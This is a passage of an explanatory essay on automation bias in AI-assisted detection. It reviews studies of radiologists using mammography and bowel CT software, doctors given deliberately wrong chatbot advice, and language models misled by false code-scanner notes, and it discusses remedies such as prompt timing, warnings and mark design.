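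These weights describe beliefs, so they don't give the two error rates. Data from ordinary practice have a similar limitation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers nearly 400 radiologists who used an AI system to look for blood clots in the lungs on more than 100,000 scans. The radiologists agreed with 84% of the system's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Like a hospital's override rate, these figures don't show which rejections were mistakes.

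### Doctors who get wrong advice from a language model

A language model can give doctors a written argument instead of a mark or a probability. In the summer of 2025, Qazi's team ran a randomised trial in Pakistan to test whether doctors would follow such advice when it was deliberately wrong. The trial is reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

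According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group got error-free suggestions, while the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and those who got the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

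The researchers assigned the groups at random, so the wrong advice must have caused the difference. But the gap probably exaggerates the harm, because the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice and had no group without advice. If doctors would have scored 75 alone, 82 with correct suggestions and 68 with wrong ones (invented numbers), the gap would be 14 points but the harm only seven. The total score also doesn't show how many correct suggestions the other group ignored, so we can't tell from this trial which error was more common.

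In a later trial by the same team, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The trial tested a remedy for automation bias by comparing doctors who were prompted to think more carefully with doctors who were not.

An older trial points towards the opposite error. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning, although the model working alone scored 16 points higher than doctors with conventional resources. Some doctors may have rejected good advice, but others may never have seen it, because a chatbot's answers depend on what the user asks.

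### When the user is itself a language model

Some software teams now give a code scanner's findings to a language model, which decides whether the code has a security flaw. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how false findings affect these decisions, using 11 model configurations and pairs of functions, each with a flawed version and a repaired one. They wrote false assurances that the safety check missing from the flawed version was there, and false alarms that it was missing from the repaired version. They compared both with true notes about the same operations.

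False assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. The accuracy of one model, deepseek-chat, on repaired code rose from 67% to 79% after a false alarm. The model disputed 80% of the false alarms in its answers but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim, it refuted about three quarters of both kinds. It could evidently detect most false assurances but usually didn't check them.

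Because some models call nearly everything flawed, Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its claim. In seven models they had not tested before, false assurances moved verdicts an average of 16 percentage points more than false alarms. The exception was kimi-k2.6, which called most functions flawed regardless of the notes. In the earlier tests, qwen-plus disputed assurances at least as often as alarms, although false assurances misled it on a later set of code.

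The experiment covers only isolated C and C++ functions with notes the researchers constructed, and language models may not respond to tools as people do. But it separates false assurances from false alarms, which Kahn and colleagues did not do when they reported their error rates. Advice that wrongly identifies an enemy aircraft as friendly is a false assurance, and advice that wrongly identifies a friendly aircraft as hostile is a false alarm.

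### What seems to decide the direction of error

People who have already committed to an answer seem to reject more correct advice than they accept wrong advice, at least when they can judge the case themselves. The cadets changed only about 19% of the answers that the algorithm contradicted, while the lay people choosing diagnoses changed nearly half. The cadets could check a guide, while the lay people had little medical knowledge. But the two tasks differed in many other ways, and Kahn and colleagues did not find that practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice.

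Doctors who consult a chatbot before answering have no earlier answer to defend, so wrong advice may influence them more. None of these studies compared consulting before answering with consulting after on the same cases, so this is only a plausible reason for the difference. The chatbot's written explanations could matter just as much.

Another feature is whether the advice leads the user to check it. A false alarm about a particular line of code shows the user where to look for evidence against it, while a false assurance gives the user a reason to move on. This difference fits the behavior of the models in Liu and Gao's experiment and of the mammogram readers who treated a missing prompt as reassurance. It explains less about a faint polyp, which can still look like a fold after the radiologist has examined it.

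How advice is described can also change how often people accept it. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested, whether it was an algorithm or a human analyst. In the public sample, the description made almost no difference.

The accuracy of the advice determines how many errors of each kind those rates produce. If the cadets kept their estimated rates but used an algorithm that was right 95% of the time, in 1,000 rounds they would follow wrong advice about four times and reject correct advice about 110 times. In screening for a rare disease, where most prompts are false, readers may accept more false prompts than they dismiss correct ones, even if they accept only a very small share of the false prompts.

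## Whether better detectors and more experienced users remove the errors

Both errors should become less common as detectors improve and users gain experience, because a more accurate detector gives fewer false prompts and a more skilled user should recognise more of the true ones. Breast screening is a good test of this, because radiologists there have had prompts since 1998 and have seen one generation of software replace another.

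### The first mammography software in ordinary use

The FDA approved the first CAD software for mammograms in 1998. The hope was that radiologists missed many cancers simply by overlooking them, and would see them once a mark drew their attention to the right spot. Early evaluations by Warren Burhenne's team supported the approval, and Alberdi and colleagues cite three later studies in which radiologists found significantly more cancers with CAD. Use of the software grew from 5% of US digital screening mammograms in 2003 to 83% in 2012, according to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*.

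Joshua Fenton's 2007 study, in which CAD led to more recalls and biopsies, covered 429,345 mammograms from 1998 to 2002. Seven of its 43 centres adopted CAD in that period. NEJM Clinician reports that specificity then fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and positive predictive value from 4.1% to 3.2%.

For every 1,000 mammograms, of which five or six belonged to women with cancer, these figures imply that radiologists recalled about 97 healthy women and found about 4.2 cancers before CAD. With CAD, they recalled about 127 healthy women and found about 4.2 cancers. The recall rate rose from about 10% to 13% with no visible gain in detection.

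These centres had only recently adopted the software, so their radiologists may still have been learning to use it. Inexperience is a weaker explanation for the results of *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, which Constance Lehman's team published in 2015, when most US screening used CAD. The study covered 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography* reports that they read 495,818 mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it, and that sensitivity, specificity and the detection rate for invasive cancer did not differ. Radiologists with CAD did find more ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts.

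Neither study randomised its readings. But if expert readers only needed a mark to see the cancers they had overlooked, they should have found more invasive cancers with CAD in a sample of this size.

### AI that marks, sorts or reads

Programs that learn from large collections of mammograms have since replaced software built around features that engineers chose. The newer programs typically score each suspicious region and the whole examination, so a clinic can use them in several ways:

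- As a *prompt*, the AI marks places for the radiologist to judge.
- As a *sorter*, it decides how many radiologists will read an examination.
- As a *separate reader*, it gives its own verdict, and radiologists meet to settle any disagreement.

Sorting can cause missed cancers even if nobody is biased, because the clinic has decided in advance to spend less effort on low-scoring cases. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* estimated this risk with Norwegian data. The 70% of examinations with the lowest scores contained 107 (1.8%) of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. The programme would have missed these cancers if nobody had read those examinations.

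The best evidence on current AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary reading by two radiologists. The AI sent each examination to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious findings. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The confidence interval rules out the 20% increase the researchers had set as their limit, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

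Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Together with the interval cancer rates, these figures imply that the radiologists found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while interval cancers fell only from about 93 to 82. So most of the extra cancers found at screening probably would not have appeared before the next round. They might have appeared later or, in some cases, never caused harm. Sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers, so harmless early lesions can't explain the whole gain.

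Radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading to do, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. The trial is good evidence for combining sorting with prompts. But because it tested the two together, its overall results don't show how often readers dismissed a true prompt or missed a cancer because no prompt marked it.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, reports that recalls fell by 20% with AI in a Danish programme and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. The reviewers think the difference depends on where a programme sets its threshold and how it settles disagreements, rather than on the algorithm.

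A German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, comes closer to measuring the response to prompts. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the AI had classified it as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert appeared. Across 260,739 examinations, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, or 48%. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

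At least one alert in 11 therefore concerned a cancer that the reader had just missed. For the old software, Nishikawa's figure was about 2,000 false marks for every mark that could reveal a missed cancer. Radiologists who use the new alerts are much more likely to learn that the alerts are worth checking. Still, readers rejected 1,156 alerts, and the acceptance rate doesn't show how many of those alerts were correct.

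The German data also allow a rough check for errors of omission. The AI tagged many examinations as normal in both groups, but only radiologists in the AI group could see the tags. Both groups sent about 5% of the tagged examinations to a consensus meeting. Radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 tagged examinations with AI (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 without it (0.23 per 1,000). The gap is consistent with the tag mildly reassuring radiologists, but it is based on very few cancers. The AI group also had a larger share of examinations tagged normal (59%, against 53%), which the researchers attribute to a bias in reading behaviour, so its tagged examinations may have contained proportionally fewer cancers.

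### AI flags that radiologists rejected together

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists and an AI system each judged the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of the three flagged an examination, it went to a consensus discussion, where radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. The table uses results from *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues.

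| Who flagged the examination | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers as a share of recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| The AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25.0% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% |

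(The recalls in the table add up to 1,353, five more than the total the researchers give.)

The radiologists recalled women whom one of them had flagged three times as often as women whom only the AI had flagged. But the women they recalled because of the AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer. Distrust of the AI could explain this pattern, but it could also arise if the radiologists applied the same standard to every flag. Suppose that 86 of the AI's flags looked suspicious on a second look and the other 1,800 looked harmless. The radiologists would then recall few of the women the AI flagged and find cancer in many of those they recalled. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes a similar caution from the researchers, that the signs in these images may have been less obvious to a radiologist.

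The cases with two flags are harder to explain in this way. When the AI and one radiologist flagged a case, the meeting recalled only 39% of the women, although at least 9.7% had cancer (61 of 632). When both radiologists flagged a case and the AI did not, the meeting recalled 57%, although only 1.4% were known to have cancer (9 of 629). The images might have justified some of that difference, but a meeting that gave the AI its proper weight would be unlikely to recall so many women from the second group. The meetings seem to have given too little weight to the AI's verdict, both when it flagged a case and when it did not.

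The 1,800 AI-only flags rejected at the meetings may have included about as many cancers as the 19 found after AI-only flags were accepted. The researchers planned to look for interval cancers once enough time had passed, but a rough guess is possible in the meantime. At the rate in MASAI's control group, about 97 of all the women screened in ScreenTrustCAD would have had an interval cancer. In the Norwegian data, the 3% of examinations with the highest AI scores contained 19% of the interval cancers, and 19% of 97 is about 18. This guess could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because the ScreenTrustCAD system flagged 5.5% of examinations rather than 3%, some of the 18 would also have had a radiologist's flag, and a high score doesn't mean that the AI marked the right place.

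Radiologists also reject each other's correct flags when no machine is involved. In a Swiss screening programme, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* found that 26.1% of interval cancers had gone to a consensus conference at the previous screening, but only 13.5% had led to further investigation. The conference had dismissed the rest, about one in eight of all interval cancers. In Norway, *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* found that women had higher odds of later cancer if radiologists had discussed and dismissed their examinations than if both readers had passed them.

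### When the machine and the reader miss the same cancers

A detector can be very accurate and still help little if it fails on the same cases as its users. Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo, two members of Alberdi's team, took this argument from engineering, where two different programs may do the same calculation so that one can catch the other's mistakes. That works only if the programs tend to make different mistakes. In general:

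chance that both miss = reader's average miss rate × machine's average miss rate + covariance of the two miss rates across cases

The covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both. An invented example has 100 cancers, 80 easy and 20 hard, and two detectors.

| | Easy cancers | Hard cancers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Reader misses alone | 4 | 16 | 20 |
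| Detector A marks | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Detector B marks | 60 | 16 | 76 |
| Reader and detector A both miss | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Reader and detector B both miss | 1 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

The reader and detector A miss the same eight cancers, although multiplying their average miss rates gives only two (20% × 10% × 100). Detector B is much less accurate, yet it would leave about half as many cancers undetected if the reader accepted every correct prompt.

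Readers don't accept every correct prompt, though. Suppose the reader accepts 90% of the useful prompts on easy cancers and 30% of those on hard ones, close to the 29% in Nishikawa's 2012 experiment. The reader then misses 14 cancers with detector A and 13.5 with B. B's advantage nearly disappears because its extra prompts are on cancers that the reader has trouble recognising. Even with a detector that marked all 100 cancers, the reader would miss almost 12. So choosing a detector that finds the cancers readers miss, as Alberdi and colleagues recommend, helps only if readers can recognise what it marks.

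In the UK trial that Alberdi's team reanalysed, the old mammography software tended to mark the cancers that readers would have recalled anyway and to miss those they would have missed. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports that, among interval cancers, the software marked 10 of the 11 that radiologists had plainly missed at the earlier screening, but only 5 of the 20 that had shown minimal signs.

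Current AI also tends to miss the cancers that radiologists miss, at least in the Norwegian data. If we count the top 3% of scores as positive, the AI flagged 81.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found but only 19.0% of the interval cancers. Overall, the radiologists missed about 23% of cancers and the AI about 33%. Their misses overlapped on 19% of cancers, compared with the roughly 8% expected if the misses had been independent.

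Part of this overlap reflects cancers that nobody could have seen. Radiologists in the Swiss study looked back at the earlier mammograms and found visible signs in only 31.1% of interval cancers. If that share held in Norway, about 560 of the 1,812 interval cancers there would have been visible, and the AI flagged at most 344 of those, or 61%. That is more than the 19% it flagged of all interval cancers, but well below the 81.5% it flagged of the cancers that radiologists found.

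A detector may also flag the right examination but mark the wrong place. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 18 interval cancers in women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. The AI gave ten examinations an intermediate or elevated score but marked the cancer in only three. RSNA's *AI catches one third of interval breast cancers* (2025) reports a better result for an algorithm that analysed three-dimensional mammograms, which marked nearly a third of the cancers.

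False prompts can overlap with human errors too. *Advanced computer-aided detection system exhibits no more false positives than experienced endoscopists* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI detector for colonoscopy with seven experts on 464 still images, half of which showed a polyp. Overall accuracy was similar, at 88% for the AI and 86% for the experts, and folds in the bowel lining caused most false positives for both. When doctors let air out of the bowel so that its wall wrinkled, the experts' sensitivity fell from 93% to 83%, and the AI's false positives rose from about 4% of polyp-free images to 22%. An endoscopist would therefore get the most false prompts when the view is worst and a true prompt is hardest to confirm.

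### A reliable aid may get less checking

People may stop checking a machine that is nearly always right, which is the other reason to doubt that accuracy is enough. The 2019 paper *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that clinicians are least likely to catch errors in a system that has been generally reliable, especially when they have several tasks to do or are at the end of a shift. In the simulated chemical plant, Manzey's students who had the most reliable alarms often accepted them without checking.

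The effect of workload is less certain. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants missed errors that the software had not flagged and acted on incorrect alerts. Neither interruptions nor more complex tasks made this worse. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors.

Final decisions can improve even if users check less. Suppose that one aid is wrong in 10% of cases and its user catches 60% of the mistakes, which leaves errors in 4% of cases. A better aid that is wrong in 2% of cases leaves errors in only 2%, even if its user never checks. Without checking, it would leave more errors than the first aid only if it were wrong in more than 4% of cases, which could happen if its accuracy later dropped and nobody noticed. Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, raises this concern in an editorial quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation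 and AI Automation Bias*. She suggests that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a change after a software update.

Her editorial accompanied an eye-tracking experiment showing that experienced readers can do badly when current AI fails. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, again with a commercial AI. For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, but for the 14 healthy cases with a false prompt, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

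These readers recalled fewer healthy women, even when the AI had wrongly marked something, which suggests that they had become more reluctant to recall anyone. The odds of recall fell by a factor of 3.8 for cancers the AI had missed and 2.4 for healthy cases it had falsely marked. As in Alberdi's 2004 comparison, a general change in willingness to recall may explain much of the apparent omission effect. The sessions also ran in a fixed order, so the readers could have changed for reasons unrelated to the AI.

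Eye tracking showed a smaller change than the fall in sensitivity. When viewing the missed cancers, the readers fixated on 0.44 places per second with AI and 0.47 without it. This 6% reduction seems too small to explain why they missed so many more cancers. They may have seen some of these cancers and taken the lack of an AI prompt as reassurance. Hall says the readers had had little exposure to AI, so they can't have come to trust it through months of good performance.

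### Beginners gain more, but experts may have more to lose

Experience with the images should help even though experience with the tool does not. Boone and colleagues compared trained radiologists who were new to bowel CT with experienced readers of the same scans, using identical software marks for both groups.

| Change with concurrent CAD, in percentage points | New to bowel CT | Experienced |
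|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, patients with any polyp | +14.1 | +4.6 |
| Specificity, patients without polyps | −6.1 | −2.7 |
| Net benefit | +11.2 | +3.2 |

Neither change was statistically significant for the experienced readers. The difference between the groups was significant for sensitivity but not for net benefit. Even with the software, the beginners found 53.2% of the patients with polyps, fewer than the 57.5% that the experienced readers found without it. By Boone and colleagues' formula, the beginners' net benefit would disappear if fewer than about 7% of patients had polyps, because the extra false positives would outweigh the extra polyps found.

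The beginners had missed more polyps, so they had more useful prompts to accept. They may also have accepted a larger share. By the same calculation as for Halligan's trial, they acted on about 20% of the useful prompts on polyps of 6 mm or more, compared with 9% for the experienced readers in concurrent reading. As with Nishikawa's less experienced radiologists, this doesn't necessarily mean the beginners trusted the software more, because the polyps experts miss are harder to recognise. Practice may also account for some of the beginners' gain.

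Mammography studies don't consistently show that beginners gain more from computer aids. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, a 2014 study of the older kind of software, sensitivity rose by 3.2 points for seven specialist breast radiologists and 2.6 points for 13 trainees. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes a July 2026 study of current AI in which general radiologists' cancer detection rose towards that of specialists. The readers in that study knew about parts of the AI workflow, and the researchers had no data on interval cancers (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

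Alberdi's team inferred from the UK mammography trial that prompts may even harm the most skilled readers. When it analysed single features instead of whole cases, the best 10% to 20% of readers appeared to miss more cancers of moderate difficulty with CAD. Galletta's team found a similar pattern with spelling and grammar checkers. When the software failed to flag a mistake, skilled writers suffered more than weaker ones.

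Better readers have more to lose by relying on the software. A reader who would find 60% of the unmarked cancers alone can lose up to 60 percentage points, while one who would find 5% can lose only five. But chance could also produce larger losses among the better readers in the mammography data, because the team's case-level analysis ranked readers by their sensitivity without CAD. Some readers at the top were probably lucky in that session and would have done worse in the next one with or without prompts, and some at the bottom would have improved. A fair test would rank the readers on a separate set of cases.

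Experience seems to offer some protection when the machine gives a wrong answer rather than no mark. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch's team in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers all chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. Their accuracy fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%, respectively, when it was wrong. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. No comparison group saw early mistakes, so we can't tell how much this contributed to the errors.

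## Which changes to prompts and procedures reduce which error

Even with better detectors and more experience, users still miss unprompted targets, dismiss true prompts and accept false ones. Hospitals and other organisations can also change when prompts appear, what they look like and what users know about them. Many of these changes only make users more or less willing to act on the machine's output, so reducing one error tends to increase another. To reduce both, a change has to give users better evidence or make them search more thoroughly.

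Much recent research measures the errors without testing a remedy. For example, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) compared how nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI had made at least one false finding on half of the scans. Most experiments on remedies are older, and several used students.

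### Searching before the prompts appear

If people have to search the whole image before they see any prompts, the prompts can't lead them to skip the unmarked parts. This is the reasoning behind second reading, which worked better than concurrent reading for larger polyps in Halligan's trial.

Kunar had 20 students each read 1,000 mammograms under two conditions. In one, the prompts were visible from the start. In the other, the students answered, saw the prompts and then answered again. They missed fewer cancers when they answered before seeing the prompts, especially when the prompt was in the wrong place, and they didn't raise more false alarms.

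Some of this improvement may have come from looking twice. Students who answered first saw every mammogram again, even when it had no prompt. The experiment had no condition in which they looked twice without prompts, so it can't separate the two effects.

The extra search also takes time. In the bowel study by Taylor and colleagues, readers took about 11 minutes per scan without software, 12 with concurrent prompts and 15 with second reading, according to Health Imaging's *Concurrent CAD utilization speeds CT colonography interpretations*. A reader pressed for time might rush the first search and count on the software to catch anything missed.

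Letting people decide whether to see the prompts worked less well. In another of Kunar's experiments, students could ask for the prompts after answering, but did so on only 34% of trials. They missed more cancers than when the prompts always appeared (32% versus 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% versus 30%). They didn't ask for prompts significantly more often when a cancer was present. Many students also rushed, and Kunar discarded about 14% of the responses, mostly because they were implausibly fast.

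Another option is to let readers click on a place on the mammogram to get the software's assessment of it. Kunar cites a study by Hupse's team in which this worked better than automatic prompts for finding masses, though cancers were common in that study and some mammograms appeared more than once. This method can't help with a cancer the reader never notices, because they have no reason to click there.

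### Recording a judgement before seeing advice

A reader can search the whole image, notice a doubtful shadow and then drop it because the software hasn't marked it. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the software could require readers to mark every feature they are considering before it shows any prompts. Readers would then have to cross out a feature to abandon it. The researchers warn that this could be cumbersome and hard to enforce when readers are busy.

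People can use the same approach with AI advice. Liu and Gao cite earlier research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to decide before seeing it. But they may then defend their first answer against correct advice, as West Point cadets often did when identifying aircraft.

A measure described by Rosbach and colleagues helps show the size of this risk:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

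A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If the advice is well-intentioned and independent of the person's own estimate, a weight of about 0.5 is generally sensible. On average, people give advice a weight of only about 0.3. Someone who first estimates 20% and then sees advice of 40% would typically move to 26%, although 30% would usually be better. In one study, however, general practitioners who used an AI to judge cancer risk gave its advice a weight of 0.54. Researchers need a first estimate from everyone to calculate this weight, so they can't tell from these figures whether committing to an answer made people more stubborn.

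The AI software in the German screening study shows its "normal" tag in the worklist before the radiologist opens the examination, but its "safety net" alert appears after the radiologist's verdict. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the software also has a tab for reading all the examinations tagged normal in quick succession. Some radiologists read these first and then switched to different software for the rest. Hiding the tag until the radiologist had decided would prevent false reassurance, but it would make this faster way of reading impossible.

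### Telling users to disregard silence

The rules for early mammography software were meant to prevent errors of omission by telling radiologists how to use it. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of screening technology, explains that the FDA required radiologists to read the images before seeing the software's marks, and not to disregard a finding just because it was unmarked.

Readers may be unable to follow the second rule, because a missing prompt can influence them without their noticing. Alberdi and colleagues also point out that the rule could be "normatively incorrect", meaning that a perfectly rational reader shouldn't follow it, because the absence of a mark is also evidence.

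We can calculate the value of this evidence with the invented detector from earlier, which marks 90% of targets and 10% of harmless cases. Again, 1% of the 10,000 cases are targets, and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. A user who obeys the rule judges the 8,920 unmarked cases as if the detector didn't exist. This user finds about four of the ten unmarked targets but raises about 310 false alarms. An ideal user would probably find none of these targets and raise about five false alarms. The obedient user therefore raises roughly 90 extra false alarms for each extra target found, but considers only 20 worthwhile.

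The rule of ignoring the absence of a prompt could still help readers who would otherwise trust it too much, such as those who don't know that their software has got worse. Alberdi and colleagues consider the rule a simpler but inferior substitute for training readers in a procedure that gives the absence of a prompt roughly the right weight.

### Showing fewer false marks

Fewer false marks should leave readers with more time for each remaining mark and less reason to expect it to be wrong. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that removing obviously false marks could also help because readers may take a correct mark on an ambiguous shadow less seriously when such marks surround it. They found many cases where readers judged a correctly marked cancer less accurately with CAD than without it, though chance variation between readings would also produce some of these.

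There is only weak evidence that fewer false marks reduce dismissals of correct ones. Zheng's experiments link less accurate prompts to missed cancers in *unmarked* areas, and the CADET II trial included too few dismissals to show whether extra marks affected them.

Designers can easily reduce the number of false marks by raising the detector's threshold, but they will also lose some true ones. In the earlier example of an invented detector, the stricter of the two settings reduces false marks from about 455 to 277 but increases the number of unmarked targets from 19 to 26.

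Alberdi and colleagues suggest that software could instead leave out marks on anything the reader has already reported. This would remove some marks without making the detector less sensitive. The German safety net similarly never alerts radiologists to examinations they have already found suspicious. Radiologists accepted nearly half of its alerts, but no comparison group saw more of them, so we can't attribute this high rate to the small number of alerts.

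### Marking a polyp on both scans

Patients have two scans in a CT bowel examination, one while face up (supine) and one while face down (prone). Fluid and stool move when the patient turns over, but a polyp stays attached to the bowel wall. Comparing the scans therefore helps a radiologist recognise a polyp, although the software may mark the polyp on only one scan.

Summers, Liu and colleagues (2010), in *CT Colonography Computer-Aided Polyp Detection*, tested whether marking a polyp on both of a patient's scans helps more than marking it on one. Four radiologists read scans from 33 patients, 21 of whom had one polyp of 6 to 9 mm. Each radiologist did two readings at least a month apart, in random order, once with every polyp marked on both scans and once with every polyp marked on only one. The radiologists examined only the places the software had marked, so if they missed a polyp, they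 had either dismissed a correct prompt or not examined it properly.

| Four radiologists combined | Mark on one scan | Marks on both scans |
|---|---|---|
| Polyps found | 50 of 84 (60%) | 60 of 84 (71%) |
| Polyps identified on both scans | 42% | 63% |
| Patients with polyps called positive | 56 of 84 (67%) | 61 of 84 (73%) |
| Patients without polyps correctly passed | 41 of 48 (85%) | 40 of 48 (83%) |

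The second mark reduced the share of missed polyps from 40% to 29%. Three radiologists found four more polyps each, and the fourth found two fewer. The average gain was statistically significant, but none of the individual changes was. The gain was smaller for patients than for polyps because with single marks, at least six of the correct patient results were lucky hits, compared with at least one with double marks. (AuntMinnie's *Requiring prone and supine CAD marks boosts VC results* reports significant gains in patient sensitivity for three radiologists, but the study's own table gives none.)

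The second mark may have helped by increasing radiologists' trust in the software or by making the polyp easier to recognise. If it had only increased trust, radiologists should also have accepted more of the false marks that appeared in the same part of the bowel on both scans. They accepted 2 of 72 such marks (2.8%), compared with 64 of 1,788 other false marks (3.6%). This suggests that the second mark made polyps easier to recognise, although the numbers are small.

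The radiologists' reasons for rejecting correct marks also suggest that recognition was the problem. In the 34 rejections with single marks, they said they had mistaken the polyp for stool 15 times, normal bowel lining eight times, fluid six times and a fold three times. In the other two cases, the mark wasn't visible on the bowel surface. A second mark can help. For example, all four radiologists found one 7 mm polyp with either kind of marking, but only one identified it on both scans when it had a single mark, compared with all four when it had two. With the second mark, they apparently didn't have to find the polyp again themselves.

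In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, the CAD researcher Janne Näppi called the design "largely artificial" because the software of the time couldn't reliably match polyps between scans. If real software often marked the same harmless fold on both scans, the second mark would be less informative and might lead radiologists to accept more false prompts. The experiment also didn't test whether the benefit would remain if radiologists searched the whole bowel.

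### Showing how suspicious the software is

A plain mark looks the same whether the software's confidence is very high or very low. Varying the mark's size or adding a number shows the reader how high it is.

In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (2008), Gilbert, Astley and colleagues studied software that drew larger marks where it found more evidence of cancer. They compared readers' decisions about mammograms with large and small marks for masses.

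| Largest mark for a mass | Women with a correctly marked cancer, recalled | Healthy women, recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 17 of 24 (71%) | 14 of 275 (5%) |
| Large | 49 of 52 (94%) | 19 of 197 (10%) |

By these figures, a large mark was about three times as strong evidence of cancer as a small one. But the researchers didn't assign the sizes at random, and the masses that looked most suspicious to the software probably looked suspicious to the readers too. The readers also searched each mammogram before seeing the marks, so they may already have decided to recall many of these women. For calcifications, larger marks made no significant difference to recalls of women with cancer, but they were associated with more recalls of healthy women.

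If mark size influences readers, larger marks could lead them to accept more false prompts that the software rates with high confidence, and smaller marks could lead them to dismiss more true prompts on subtle cancers. Dismissing those true prompts is a serious risk because readers need the most help with subtle cancers. Gilbert and colleagues found that marks on calcifications tended to be smaller for cancers diagnosed longer after the screening.

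Showing numbers had no clear benefit in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments with coloured dots or in Agarwal's experiment with radiologists. A graded prompt needs an explanation of what each grade has meant in practice, such as how many of the last 100 marks of that size turned out to be cancers.

### Warning people that the machine makes mistakes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that helping users form accurate expectations of a system could reduce automation bias. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested warnings on students they had trained to find cancers in mammograms.

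In the first experiment, 20 students read that the prompts could greatly help people find cancers, and another 20 read that the prompts were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. This mild warning had no significant effect. In the next two experiments, the researchers told one group to use the prompts. They told the other group that the prompts were often wrong and added, "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them."

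Students who received the strong warning accepted fewer false prompts, both when half of the mammograms contained a cancer and when only 10% did. They also missed fewer cancers that lay outside a wrongly placed prompt, but only when cancers were common. In both experiments, the warning did not significantly reduce the number of cancers they missed in mammograms without a prompt.

Students told to ignore the prompts still found more cancers when the prompt was correct and raised more false alarms when it was wrong. This is evidence that people can't fully obey such an instruction. It also explains why the warning didn't significantly increase misses of correctly marked cancers. But the cancers in these experiments were easy to recognise once someone looked at them. With a faint cancer, a warned reader might look at the marked spot and still dismiss it.

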